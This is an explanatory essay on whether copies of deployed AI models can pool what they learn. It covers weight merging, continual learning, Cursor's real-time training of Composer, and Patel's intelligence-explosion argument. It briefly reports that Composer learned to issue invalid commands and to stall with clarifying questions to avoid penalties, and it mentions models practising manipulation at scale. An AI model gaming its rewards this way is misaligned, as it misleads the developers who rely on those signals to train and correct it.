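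The choice of method mattered much less than the choice of tasks. In one group, replacing a single incompatible task reduced the worst loss from 70.8 to 17.8 per cent. Cao and colleagues found that the best warning sign was a large difference in how the specialists represent the same inputs internally, and that measures of conflict between their weight changes were nearly useless. Lee and colleagues got useful predictions from weight changes, though their score missed two of the seven failures. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures that failed for Cao and colleagues were proportions, such as the share of weights that two models had moved in opposite directions, and measures of that kind failed for Lee and colleagues too. Lee and colleagues' successful score also depends on how far the weights moved. Two models can still merge safely when most of their weights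 moved in opposite directions, as long as neither model's weights moved far.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found what seems to be the opposite pattern as the number of models grows. They trained specialists in nine subjects, from algebra to biology, and tested 10,866 merged models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. The average prediction error across all nine subjects fell as they merged more specialists, and it closely followed the formula

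error = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists, *b* is a small correction, and the floor and *A* depend on the size of the model. Ignoring *b*, going from one specialist to two achieves half of all the improvement that merging could ever bring, and going from nine to ten achieves about 1 per cent. In the experiments, six of the nine specialists were enough for 90 per cent of the measured gain.

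Both findings can hold because the two groups measured different things. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured how well one model performs across all nine subjects, and each new specialist can add knowledge of a subject that the others may lack. Cao and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's own skill survives, which is harder to preserve with eight models than with two. The theory behind the error formula also predicts that as the number of specialists grows, the combined change approaches the average of all their changes, so the contribution of anything only one of them learned shrinks toward zero.

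In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used methods that search for good combinations of specialists. With one method, the merged model's score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8 with two specialists to 15.8 with four, then fell to 15.4 with ten. Its score on common-sense questions peaked at 71.1 with six. They argue that each new specialist adds less because its changes overlap with those already merged.

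Merging can work better when specialists get extra training beforehand. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) uses this training to make each specialist's changes disturb other tasks less. The best language model made this way outperformed the specialists that went into it, and beat the strongest earlier method by up to 2.9 per cent. This is a gain from pooling, though the extra training requires more computation. The largest pool that Wang, Gu and colleagues tried had 16 models, far short of ten thousand copies.

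### Merging again and again

Interference grows as the copies drift apart, so a company could limit it by merging often. The copies would start identical, learn separately for a while, merge, load the merged weights and repeat. If interference always grew with the square root of training, as it did for the Japanese and medical models, merging every hour instead of every day would cut the interference at each merge to about a fifth. Merging after every training step would remove the problem, and would be the same as ordinary parallel training.

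Frequent merging has its own problems. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten thousand copies would send 20,000 terabytes at every merge. Training only a small set of extra weights would greatly reduce the amount of data sent, but it would also limit how much each copy could change. Some lessons also take longer to arrive than the time between merges. The dentist may not complain until the next day, after the company has merged 24 times.

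A company that can see the records of every copy's work has less reason to merge weights. It can keep the copies frozen and train a single model on their combined records. The models don't drift apart during training, because only one is being trained. Federated learning and merging are most useful when the data cannot leave the place where it was produced, or when different teams have already trained their own models.

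Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards and penalties. It uses these to adjust all the model's weights, tests whether the new version has lost any abilities, and releases it if the results are good. Every user then gets a model that has learned from all the other users' sessions.

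The gains are modest so far. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of sessions. The model also found ways to avoid penalties. At first the company discarded any session with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. The engineers fixed both problems.

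Composer is the closest example in these sources to the overnight procedure, and it can run more often, several times a day. But its users all ask for roughly the same kind of work, and the lessons seem to concern general habits that show up across thousands of sessions. The published figures do not show whether Composer would remember something that came up in only one session.

### Waiting for the next model

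Developers can also use a slower method that needs no new technique. They can save records of the copies' work, pick out the useful ones, and add them to the next model's training data. Because training mixes the new records with everything else, the model can learn from them without losing its older abilities. The next model can have a completely different design, since the lessons are passed on as text. Written experience libraries would make good training data because agents have already picked out the lessons.

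The main drawback is delay. A lesson that a copy learns in January cannot help anyone until developers have trained and tested the next model, which takes months. A lesson from one dental practice would also be only a few sentences among the trillions of words in the training data.

Developers can make a rare lesson more prominent by writing more training text about it. Researchers at Georgia Tech built a system called Synapse to do this for news, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. They invented elections, sports results and disasters set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. A second language model turned each event into articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the researchers trained existing models on these. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, then answered 79 per cent of questions about the events correctly, compared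 with 54 per cent under an alternative method. The models were less reliable on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and looking those up in a database still worked better. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material and then use it to update its weights.

### Keeping old abilities

Any company that updates a model often, whether by merging or by further training, has to prevent catastrophic forgetting each time. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes the main remedies. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. It works only if suitable material is still available, and it makes each update take longer. Regularization limits changes to important weights. For example, DeepMind's 2017 method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights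 matter most for earlier tasks and slows changes to them, but fewer weights are left free to learn as lessons accumulate. A third remedy adds new weights for each new skill, which makes the model steadily larger.

Google's Nested Learning instead divides a model into blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks take in current information, and slow ones keep more stable knowledge. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) states that the aim is to reduce forgetting "or even completely avoid" it. The tests used models of 340 million to 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* notes that the lead over rival designs was small.

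A later paper by the same researchers, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), says that this design postpones forgetting by moving knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones, but everything still has to fit into the same number of weights. Their new method gives the model periods of "sleep", when it takes in little or no new information. During sleep, the model switches on unused weights in a slower block and distils recent knowledge into them, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then makes up practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, and trains on the best of them.

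Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a Google training method let a model learn to translate one unfamiliar language after another with hardly any drop in performance on the earlier ones, whereas ordinary further training made it forget them. Google also tried the method on an open model with 8 billion weights. The method's distillation step can in principle use several smaller models as teachers for a larger one, which would be a form of pooling, but the published results that Search Engine Journal summarizes concern a single model consolidating its own memories.

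### Weight learning in December 2026

A model can now improve its own weights without any training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics practice problems. In each session, the model could write programs to inspect and change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to compare versions. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to reason out every change. After a final check on reserved problems, the model saw how its edit had performed and chose whether to submit or withdraw it.

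In the first eight such sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times. The best edit took a few hours on a single chip and raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from the edited model finishing more answers. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves, and the accuracy of one with 9 billion weights fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

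All the copies have the same weights, so a company could load such an edit into every copy at once and spread one copy's lesson without diluting it. But each session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the experiment did not test whether edits from two copies would work together. They might well interfere, as separately trained changes do. Also, the 6.6 points came from fixing a general weakness at mathematics, while a worker's lessons are mostly about the facts and customs of a particular job.

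Several young companies sell businesses a service that updates a model's weights with lessons from their work. Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that investors valued at $300 million, connects to a customer's software, gathers data on how well an open model performs, and uses the data to retrain the model automatically. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, according to Inc. Russia. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offers a competing service. Customers get versions of a model adapted to their own work, so the lessons reach every copy inside one firm but don't pass to other firms.

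No leading lab appears to offer a general assistant whose weights learn from daily use and share the lessons among all its users. Google has published its sleep method but has not put it into a product. Anthropic announced a process called dreaming in November 2026, but it revises a model's written notes and leaves the weights unchanged. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) ("Anthropic teaches its AI models to dream so they can correct their own memories") describes a Claude model playing a Pokémon game. The model had placed a building on the wrong side of a mountain in its notes, and fell off the same ledge three times as a result. Between sessions it compared its notes with the full record of play and corrected the mistake, and it then got through.

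Labs have a commercial reason for caution as well as a technical one. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's magazine that customers trust a model because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today". If the weights changed every night, a bank that had spent weeks testing a model could not rely on those tests. It would have to check each new version or trust the developer to do so.

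## When would pooled learning feed on itself?

If developers solved the problems described in the last two sections, a company could combine the lessons of ten thousand copies every night without damaging the model. The model would then improve every day, but the gains would compound only if the lessons brought in more experience or helped the model learn more from each experience.

### Patel's argument

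Patel set out the idea of a broadly deployed intelligence explosion in June 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that contains the saxophone example. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will eventually learn on the job as people do, by examining their failures and picking up small improvements with practice.
2. Businesses will use copies of them throughout the economy, in many different jobs.
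3. The copies can combine what they learn, which people cannot.
4. One AI is therefore learning, in effect, to do every job in the world.

Patel concludes that such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if nobody improved its algorithms any further. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person.)

The fourth step requires lessons from one workplace to be useful in others, and Patel's own account of work gives some reason to doubt that they would be. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel's second essay on the subject, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train an AI to do it. Patel thought the researcher had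 missed why human workers are valuable, which is that nobody has to build one training program to teach them how a particular lab prepares its slides and then another for the next small task.

That is a good reason to want AIs that learn on the job, but knowing how one lab prepares its slides does little to help a copy in another lab. The more a job depends on local knowledge, the more a company gains from on-the-job learning and the less it gains from pooling. General skills, such as using a web browser, do transfer, and Patel agrees that it makes sense to train those into a model once. The ability to learn a new lab's habits quickly might transfer too.

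Even if every lesson transferred, the four steps would not be enough for an explosion. An AI that had learned every human job would be extraordinarily capable, because it could combine ideas from fields that no one person can master together, such as surgery, tax law and chip design. But what people know about their jobs is finite, so copies that were only catching up with it would learn quickly at first and then slow down as less remained. Growth can keep accelerating only if the gains feed back into learning. The most obvious way is commercial, since a better model gets more work, which gives it more to learn from.

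The speed also depends on how much computing the learning takes, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a comment on the June essay. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use 10^27 in a single training run, about 3,300 times as many. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as a person does with as little computing, developers would already have enough hardware to produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. Greenblatt infers that AIs will either learn less from each experience or need more computing to learn as much. If they need a very large amount of computing, the explosion might not be rapid.

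### Which part of the system learns?

Patel's four steps don't specify how the lessons get from the copies into one system. The December essay reports a suggestion that the AI researcher Beren Millidge made to Patel in conversation. Agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would distil the lessons of all the agents in batches. The agents could be quite specialized, each with what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls a "cognitive core" (roughly, the ability to reason without a large store of facts) plus the knowledge and skills for its own job.

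This arrangement relies on distillation, so it avoids some of the trouble with averaging weights. Pooling would compound if a lesson the dentist's copy brought back improved the core, for example by teaching it to check its assumptions before committing to a plan. Every agent the company later built on that core would then learn its own job a little better. If the lesson improved only the booking agents, the pool would be a collection of separate skills, each growing at the pace of its own experience.

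A commenter on the December essay argues that individual agents may not need to learn, because the whole collective could be the learner. The collective would study records of its agents' work and talk to customers, and might discover that it was losing business because it was bad at some task. It could then have the equivalent of thousands of engineers build practice environments for that task, train on them, and update every agent. The commenter assumes that the collective would still need perhaps 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it could learn faster. If a person needs 100 days of practice, for instance, the collective needs 100,000 days' worth, which 20,000 copies can gather in five days.

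The method fails for tasks that many copies cannot try at once. The commenter's example is winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. For work that copies can do in parallel, the proposal makes Patel's first step unnecessary, because it would work with copies whose weights stayed frozen between updates. It also makes Patel's explosion harder to distinguish from a software intelligence explosion, since agents that find a model's weaknesses, build training environments and retrain the model are doing AI research.

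Learning in this way is wasteful, but that matters little if enough people use the result. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another essay by Patel, describes how developers already teach a model one skill. At least hundreds of experts write examples and grading rules, and the model attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student might try it once or twice. This still pays because the developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a skill cost $1 million, to invent a figure, that would be a tenth of a cent per session over a billion sessions, but $1,000 per use for a single lab that used it 1,000 times. The macrophage slides are closer to the single lab's case, so training for them would be expensive per use unless AI engineers made it nearly free.

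### How much can a million copies learn in a day?

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that copies of a large model in 2030 could together gain about 2,500 years of human-speed learning every day. He credits Hinton with the underlying argument. The estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes a huge number of chips, which the company can then use to run copies of it.

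Steinhardt began with GPT-3. Training it took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and the finished model needs 3.5 × 10^11 operations to process one token. The same amount of computing used for training could therefore process about 9 × 10^11 tokens. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens, so that many tokens would equal about 3,400 years of human thinking.

Steinhardt assumed the 2030 model would take 10^28 operations to train, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. The years of thinking grow more slowly than the training computation, because some of the extra computation goes into making the model bigger, and a bigger model takes more computation to run. Under the usual rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, the years grow with the square root of the training computation, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than it should have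 been for the computation used to train it, which adds another factor of four. Multiplying 3,400 years by 180 and by 4 gives about 2.5 million years. Steinhardt reduced this to 1.8 million, mainly because developers were likely to run short of training text.

The company's chips can do 1.8 million years of thinking in the time the training run takes. If the run lasts at most 1.2 years, they can run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed, which Steinhardt rounded down to a million. A million copies gain a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500. A second estimate, based on how many people might use a popular chatbot at the same time, also came to about a million copies.

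This is reasonable as a count of hours, but a million people's first day at work doesn't teach the same things as one person's 2,500 years. A million trainee dentists would all learn where the instruments are, but one day is too soon to learn whether a filling lasts. Experienced workers learned much of what they know by seeing the consequences of earlier decisions, or by attempting things that only made sense after years of simpler work. Nightly pooling helps, because every copy starts the second day with what the whole group learned on the first. After a year, the million copies have been through 365 rounds of learning, but they have had only one year to see whether the fillings fail.

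The hours also differ in quality. One reader of Steinhardt's estimate objected that a person with 2,500 years to learn would look for gaps in their own knowledge and pursue hard subjects in depth. A chatbot answers whatever people ask, and people mostly ask for things they expect it to do well. A collective that chose what to practise would do better.

Parallel learning therefore suits skills that a learner can practise in short, separate attempts. Steinhardt gives the worrying example of manipulation. A con artist learns by practising on hundreds of people, while a model talking to a million people at once gains 114 years of practice in an hour. The agents that shared a memory in Yamanaka and colleagues' experiment also answered short, separate questions, so their nearly perfect tenfold speed-up is weak evidence about slower kinds of work.

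### The millionth consultant

Extra copies may also add less and less to the pool. Patel gives the example of AI consultants in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The first 1,000 would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next 1,000 would learn less. Patel doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and guesses that the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies at work. Under a power law with diminishing returns, each doubling of the number of copies multiplies what they know by the same factor, which is less than two.

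Such a law can arise when some problems are much rarer than others. Suppose the second most common problem in consulting turns up a quarter as often as the most common one, the third a ninth as often, and the *k*th 1/*k*² as often. The consultants will probably have met a problem once they have handled enough cases to expect it about once. After *T* cases, they will therefore have met roughly the √*T* most common problems, ignoring a constant close to 1. A thousand cases reveal about 32 problems, and a million reveal about 1,000.

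If each consultant handles one case, the first thousand consultants discover about 32 problems, while the last thousand of the million discover half a problem. On these numbers, Patel is right that the millionth consultant learns almost nothing. But the million together know about 32 times as many problems as the first thousand.

The extra problems are rare by definition, so the pool's value depends on how much rare problems matter. Another commenter on Patel's essay argues that many jobs have long tails of unusual cases. In AI research or physical work, the commenter expects even the billionth copy to see important things that all the others missed, and also thinks that automating a whole job is worth far more than automating 90 or 99 per cent of it. In the consulting example, the share of cases with an unfamiliar problem falls from about 2 per cent after a thousand cases to less than 0.1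 per cent after a million. A firm might need a human expert on call at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

The commenter and the essayist could both be right, but about different jobs. Patel's essay on data similarly distinguishes jobs like bank teller, which were so predictable that machines took over much of the work long ago, from jobs like software engineering, which bring unfamiliar problems every day. Jobs with a long tail of rare problems would benefit most from a very large pool, but they would also need a good method of pooling, since averaging weights dilutes rare lessons the most.

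### A simple growth model

Diminishing returns slow the pool's learning, while the extra work that a better model attracts speeds it up. Two equations can show which effect is stronger. They are only an illustration, and their numbers are invented.

Let *T* be all the experience that the copies have pooled so far, and *K* the useful knowledge they have gained from it:

*K* = *T*^*b*

The exponent *b* sets how quickly returns diminish. At *b* = 1 they do not diminish at all. At *b* = 0.5, as in the consulting example, a thousandfold rise in experience gives about 32 times the knowledge. The second equation makes the arrival of new experience depend on knowledge:

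growth of *T* per year = *c* × *K*^*g* = *c* × *T*^(*b*×*g*)

Here *c* is a constant, and *g* sets how much more experience a better model brings in. When knowledge doubles, the flow of new experience doubles if *g* is 1, quadruples if *g* is 2, and rises eightfold if *g* is 3.

The result depends on *b* × *g*. If it is exactly 1, the flow is proportional to the experience already in the pool, like interest on savings. Growth is then exponential, and every doubling of experience takes the same time. If it is below 1, the flow still rises, but more slowly than the pool, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is then polynomial, with *T* eventually rising as time to the power 1/(1 − *b* × *g*), which is time squared when *b* × *g* is 0.5. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *T* reaches infinity in a finite time.

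The table shows how long the pool would take to reach 10, 100 and 1,000 times its starting experience if *b* = 0.5 and the copies begin at a pace that would double their experience in one year.

| *g* | *b* × *g* | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Growth of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 years | 99 years | 999 years | Constant |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 61 years | Polynomial |
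| 2 | 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years | Runaway, infinite at 2 years |

In every row, knowledge has grown about 32-fold by the time experience has grown 1,000-fold, so the rows differ only in how long that takes. Raising *g* from 1 to 2 cuts the time from 61 years to 7.

With *g* = 1 there is real feedback, because 32 times the knowledge brings in 32 times as much experience per year. But knowledge still rises in a straight line, since diminishing returns exactly cancel the benefit of the extra experience. Knowledge grows faster over time only if *b* × (1 + *g*) is more than 1. With *b* at 0.5, *g* must be above 1 for this to happen, and must be 2 for exponential growth. So a company could win more business every year because of what its model had learned, while the model learned no faster than before.

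No real system would follow the bottom row for long, because experience can't arrive faster than the available chips can run copies or customers can find work for those copies. Once the flow of experience reaches either limit, it stops rising, even if the model keeps learning. With *b* = 0.5, each further doubling of knowledge takes four times the total experience. In the equations, a million copies' first day also counts the same as one copy's million days, so the results probably overstate how much parallel work would teach.

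### What is known about *b* and *g*

Knowledge has no natural unit, but this matters little for the product of *b* and *g*. Measuring knowledge by the square of *K*, for example, would double *b* and halve *g*, leaving the product unchanged. The product is roughly the percentage by which the flow of new experience rises when the pool grows by 1 per cent. A company with good records could try to measure that, though it would have to separate the effect of pooled lessons from those of cheaper chips, better algorithms and advertising.

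For *b*, the best data come from ordinary training. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models fitted their prediction error with the formula

error = floor + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the amount of training text, and the floor, *A* and *B* are constants. The last term is the error due to limited data. A thousandfold increase in data divides it by about seven, so if one counts knowledge as the inverse of this error, *b* is 0.28. Exponential growth would then require *g* to be about 3.6.

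A bigger model changes this only slightly. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that the error from limited model size and the error from limited data add together. If the developer has divided the budget well, the two are similar in size. An infinitely large model would remove the first, so the second could nearly double without any loss in performance. With these exponents, the model could then manage with about a ninth of the data, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives.

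People learn from far less data than AI models do. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 years of earlier life count as preparation, that is at least a thousand times less data than self-driving cars have needed. Patel argues that evolution didn't do most of people's training in advance, because the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is much too small to hold a trained network.

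This gap is enormous, but it may not affect *b*. If an AI needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person to reach any given level, then *K* = (*T*/100,000)^*b*, and the exponent is unchanged. Growth would be slower throughout, but whether it was polynomial or exponential would not change. Patel suspects that people follow a different curve, in which case an AI that learned as they do might have a higher *b* as well. Nobody knows whether they do, because we can't observe how a person's learning would scale over a thousand lifetimes.

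Evidence about learning from experience, as opposed to text, mostly suggests a low *b*. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to get an improvement like the one between two GPT generations. Ord based the estimate on published results for OpenAI's reasoning models. It concerns computing and the training methods of the time, so it is only a rough guide. Gains also tailed off quickly with FLEX's arithmetic lessons, in Epoch AI's longer board-game runs, and in Wang, Gu and colleagues' merged models.

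All of these systems learned within a narrow range of tasks, and experience from thousands of different jobs might keep yielding new lessons for much longer. It might also teach the model how to learn. A good test of this, proposed by one of Patel's commenters, is whether models trained in more kinds of practice environment pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once they are in use. If they do, and if the effect kept growing with the number of environments, *b* would rise as the pool grew, and growth could accelerate even with a modest *g*. Epoch AI's results show that newer models get more out of their own notes, but developers had changed much else about those models.

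There is much less evidence about *g*. If *b* is between 0.3 and 0.5, exponential growth requires *g* to be between 2 and about 3.3, which means that doubling a model's knowledge would have to bring in four to ten times as much experience. Patel gives several reasons to think demand could respond this strongly once AIs can learn on the job. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so there is a lot of paid work that AIs could take on. Hiring a person is slow and risky, whereas a new copy of a model that has already proved itself could read a company's files in minutes and acquire the skills of the copies already working there.

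The response could also be very uneven. Patel notes that the best people in a field contribute a disproportionate share of its value, and a few AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to their employers while a hopeless one adds almost nothing. Models might therefore attract little extra work as they improved from poor to average, then a great deal as they approached the level of the best people. A commenter's point about automating the last few per cent of a job suggests the same pattern. So *g* could be well below 1 for years, rise above 3 for a while, and fall again once the best customers had all the copies they wanted. In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics did, which would fit a low *g* up to then.

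Human history is a partial precedent. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that companies of millions of AIs would innovate much faster than human ones because the AIs would be so numerous and would transfer knowledge perfectly. The essay quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that some societies are more inventive than others largely because information moves more freely in them. It adds that population size has been the key input to innovation for thousands of years. More people had more ideas, and better ideas about farming fed more people. That feedback weakened when people in richer societies began to have fewer children, even though their knowledge was still growing.

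A company can add copies of a model much faster than it can add people, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run. If its model had learned twice as much, the company might find customers for four times as many copies but still have to wait for data centers to be built.

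## What stands in the way of pooling experience from real work?

The growth model treated all the work that copies do as experience, but at present almost none of it teaches the AI model anything. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing to run models for users. In that work a model deals with the problems people actually have and makes its most instructive mistakes, but its weights stay frozen. Patel compares the model to a genius graduate student who studies endless classroom cases and has never had an internship.

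### Work that nobody can replay

Developers are good at teaching a model tasks that it can attempt over and over. To train it in programming, they give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and have each one try to add the same missing feature. Automatic tests show which attempts worked. Since the agents all started with the same software, any difference in the results must come from what they did.

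Patel thinks that having a result a computer can check is only part of what makes a task easy to train, though many people assume it is enough. He gives the example of using websites, where it is simple to check whether an agent ordered the right item, yet models have improved much more slowly than at programming. Part of the reason may be that video fills up the context quickly, at about a million tokens an hour. Another obstacle is that a thousand agents can't practise on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but so far this takes a lot of human labour. Patel expects AI programmers to take over that work and the problem with websites to go away.

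Nobody can simulate a court case well enough to learn from the simulation. A lawyer argues the case once, may wait a year for the verdict, and cannot rerun the trial with one question changed to see whether that question won it. Building a company or running an election campaign poses the same problem, and conditions will have changed by the next attempt.

Pooling would help here, up to a point. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain way of questioning witnesses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. Detecting that reliably would take about 3,100 cases, half with the technique and half without. A lawyer with 20 trials a year would need more than 150 years, while ten thousand copies of an AI lawyer with one case each would have enough after a single round of trials, though they would still have to wait for the verdicts. They could also overestimate the technique's effect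 if they tended to use it in cases that were already strong. That cannot happen when a thousand agents start from the same case.

The products that do learn from use avoid the problem by learning the same thing from every user. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, and in each one it predicts whether the user will accept the edit. Patel knows of no model that learns different things from different users this way, because one user's sessions contain too little data to train on.

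A model can learn a lot from a single session in its context, but storing that context takes a large amount of memory. Patel calculates that each token in the context of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, takes up 320 kilobytes. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into the model's 70 billion weights, or about 0.075 bits per token, which is 35 million times less. A model that kept everything it had seen at work in its context would soon run out of memory.

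#### Getting more from one session

Patel describes two ways to move a session's lessons into the weights. In one, on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the model with a whole session in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student attempts a task, and training nudges each token it writes toward what the teacher would have predicted at that point. If the student starts to put a long dental procedure into a half-hour slot, the teacher, which has read the dentist's complaint, favours a longer slot. The method needs no outside judgment of the result, and it guides the student at every token instead of giving one reward at the end. It also tends to change only what matters for the task, which should limit catastrophic forgetting. But the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes, such as a wrong idea of why it won a case.

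Patel's other idea is for a model to build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. Patel calls this dreaming, but unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, it would change the model's weights. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, shows why this might work. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person with the same amount of practice, but it simulated dozens of games for every step it took in the real one. An Atari game is far easier to simulate than a law firm, and Patel considers this idea much more speculative than the first.

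#### Is the gap one of kind or of degree?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks AIs could learn at work in much the way people do, and are just worse at it for now. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Greenblatt suggests that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AIs are worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for a favourable judgment, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt says AIs are improving at both.

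Cursor's Composer is an example of the first gap. It learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. The evidence that the second gap is closing is weak. When another reader asked for evidence, Greenblatt conceded there was no great public evidence of recent gains in reinforcement learning algorithms, but cited the companies' strong incentives and the long record of efficiency gains in ordinary training.

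Greenblatt went further in a debate with Patel in the summer of 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt expects a model trained on a wide enough variety of strange tasks to carry the skill over to work it could never practise, and says it is hard to name any mental task at which AIs have not improved at all. Patel is less sure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this, but wonders how practice at office tasks could prepare a model to build a business if practice at short tasks doesn't even prepare it for long ones.

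Greenblatt also suggested turning real work into training tasks. When an agent's experiment turns out well, developers can rebuild the situation as an exercise and train on it. This seems promising for AI research, where much of the work happens on computers, but much less promising for trials.

Finally, Greenblatt doubts that the hard cases matter much, because AIs that were extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world even if they couldn't win a court case. That may well be true, but it doesn't remove the obstacle to pooling, because those AIs would get their abilities from research rather than from the experience of millions of copies at work.

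### Lessons that firms keep to themselves

The most valuable lessons often belong to somebody. If a copy working for a bank learns a better way to spot bad loans, the bank will want to keep that method out of the pool because every other bank would like to have it.

Under their current terms, AI companies can pool data from individuals more freely than data from firms. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on individual ChatGPT users' data unless they opt out, but on business customers' data only if they opt in. OpenAI also promises that a model customized for one firm stays with that firm. Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default. Since April 24, 2026, Microsoft's GitHub has trained on individuals' use of its programming assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out, but the change does not apply to Copilot's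 business plans.

Firms have objected even to AI companies storing their conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic began to keep all conversations with a powerful new model, Claude Fable 5, for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions. Many businesses then declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI test, refused to run its verified tests on it because that would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and in September announced a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and their own staff will review anything suspicious. Some customers had said that regulations tightly limit who may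 see material such as legal advice or drug-safety reports. In November the 30-day rule was still the default for Fable 5 and its successors, with a temporary exception for eligible firms, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Anthropic had said it would not train on these records without permission. Firms that resist storage on those terms will presumably resist training more strongly.

#### Pooling inside one firm

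A firm can pool its own lessons without helping a rival. GitHub tested this on a small scale by training on data from Microsoft's employees, and users then accepted more of the model's suggestions, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

The newsletter Pathways AI describes a larger version, in which each department's agents would update their weights every night from that day's work. The company would merge the agents from time to time, perhaps into a "CEO agent" with knowledge from every department. But firms keep some information in separate departments on purpose, and a model that had learned from personnel files might reveal their contents to anyone who asked the right question.

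Pathways AI expects privacy and security to rule out merging what AI systems learn at different firms. It suggests that a holding company could instead buy many businesses and pool their experience, or that firms could sell one another trained models or collections of notes with the personal details removed. It adds that firms might prefer notes to weights because many of them use models from several AI companies, and only notes can move between those models.

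#### Discounts and pressure

In the eight predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that AI companies may subsidize customers who let a model learn from their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and may withhold their best models from customers who refuse. Customers would also want a model that gets better with every session, even at the risk of lock-in.

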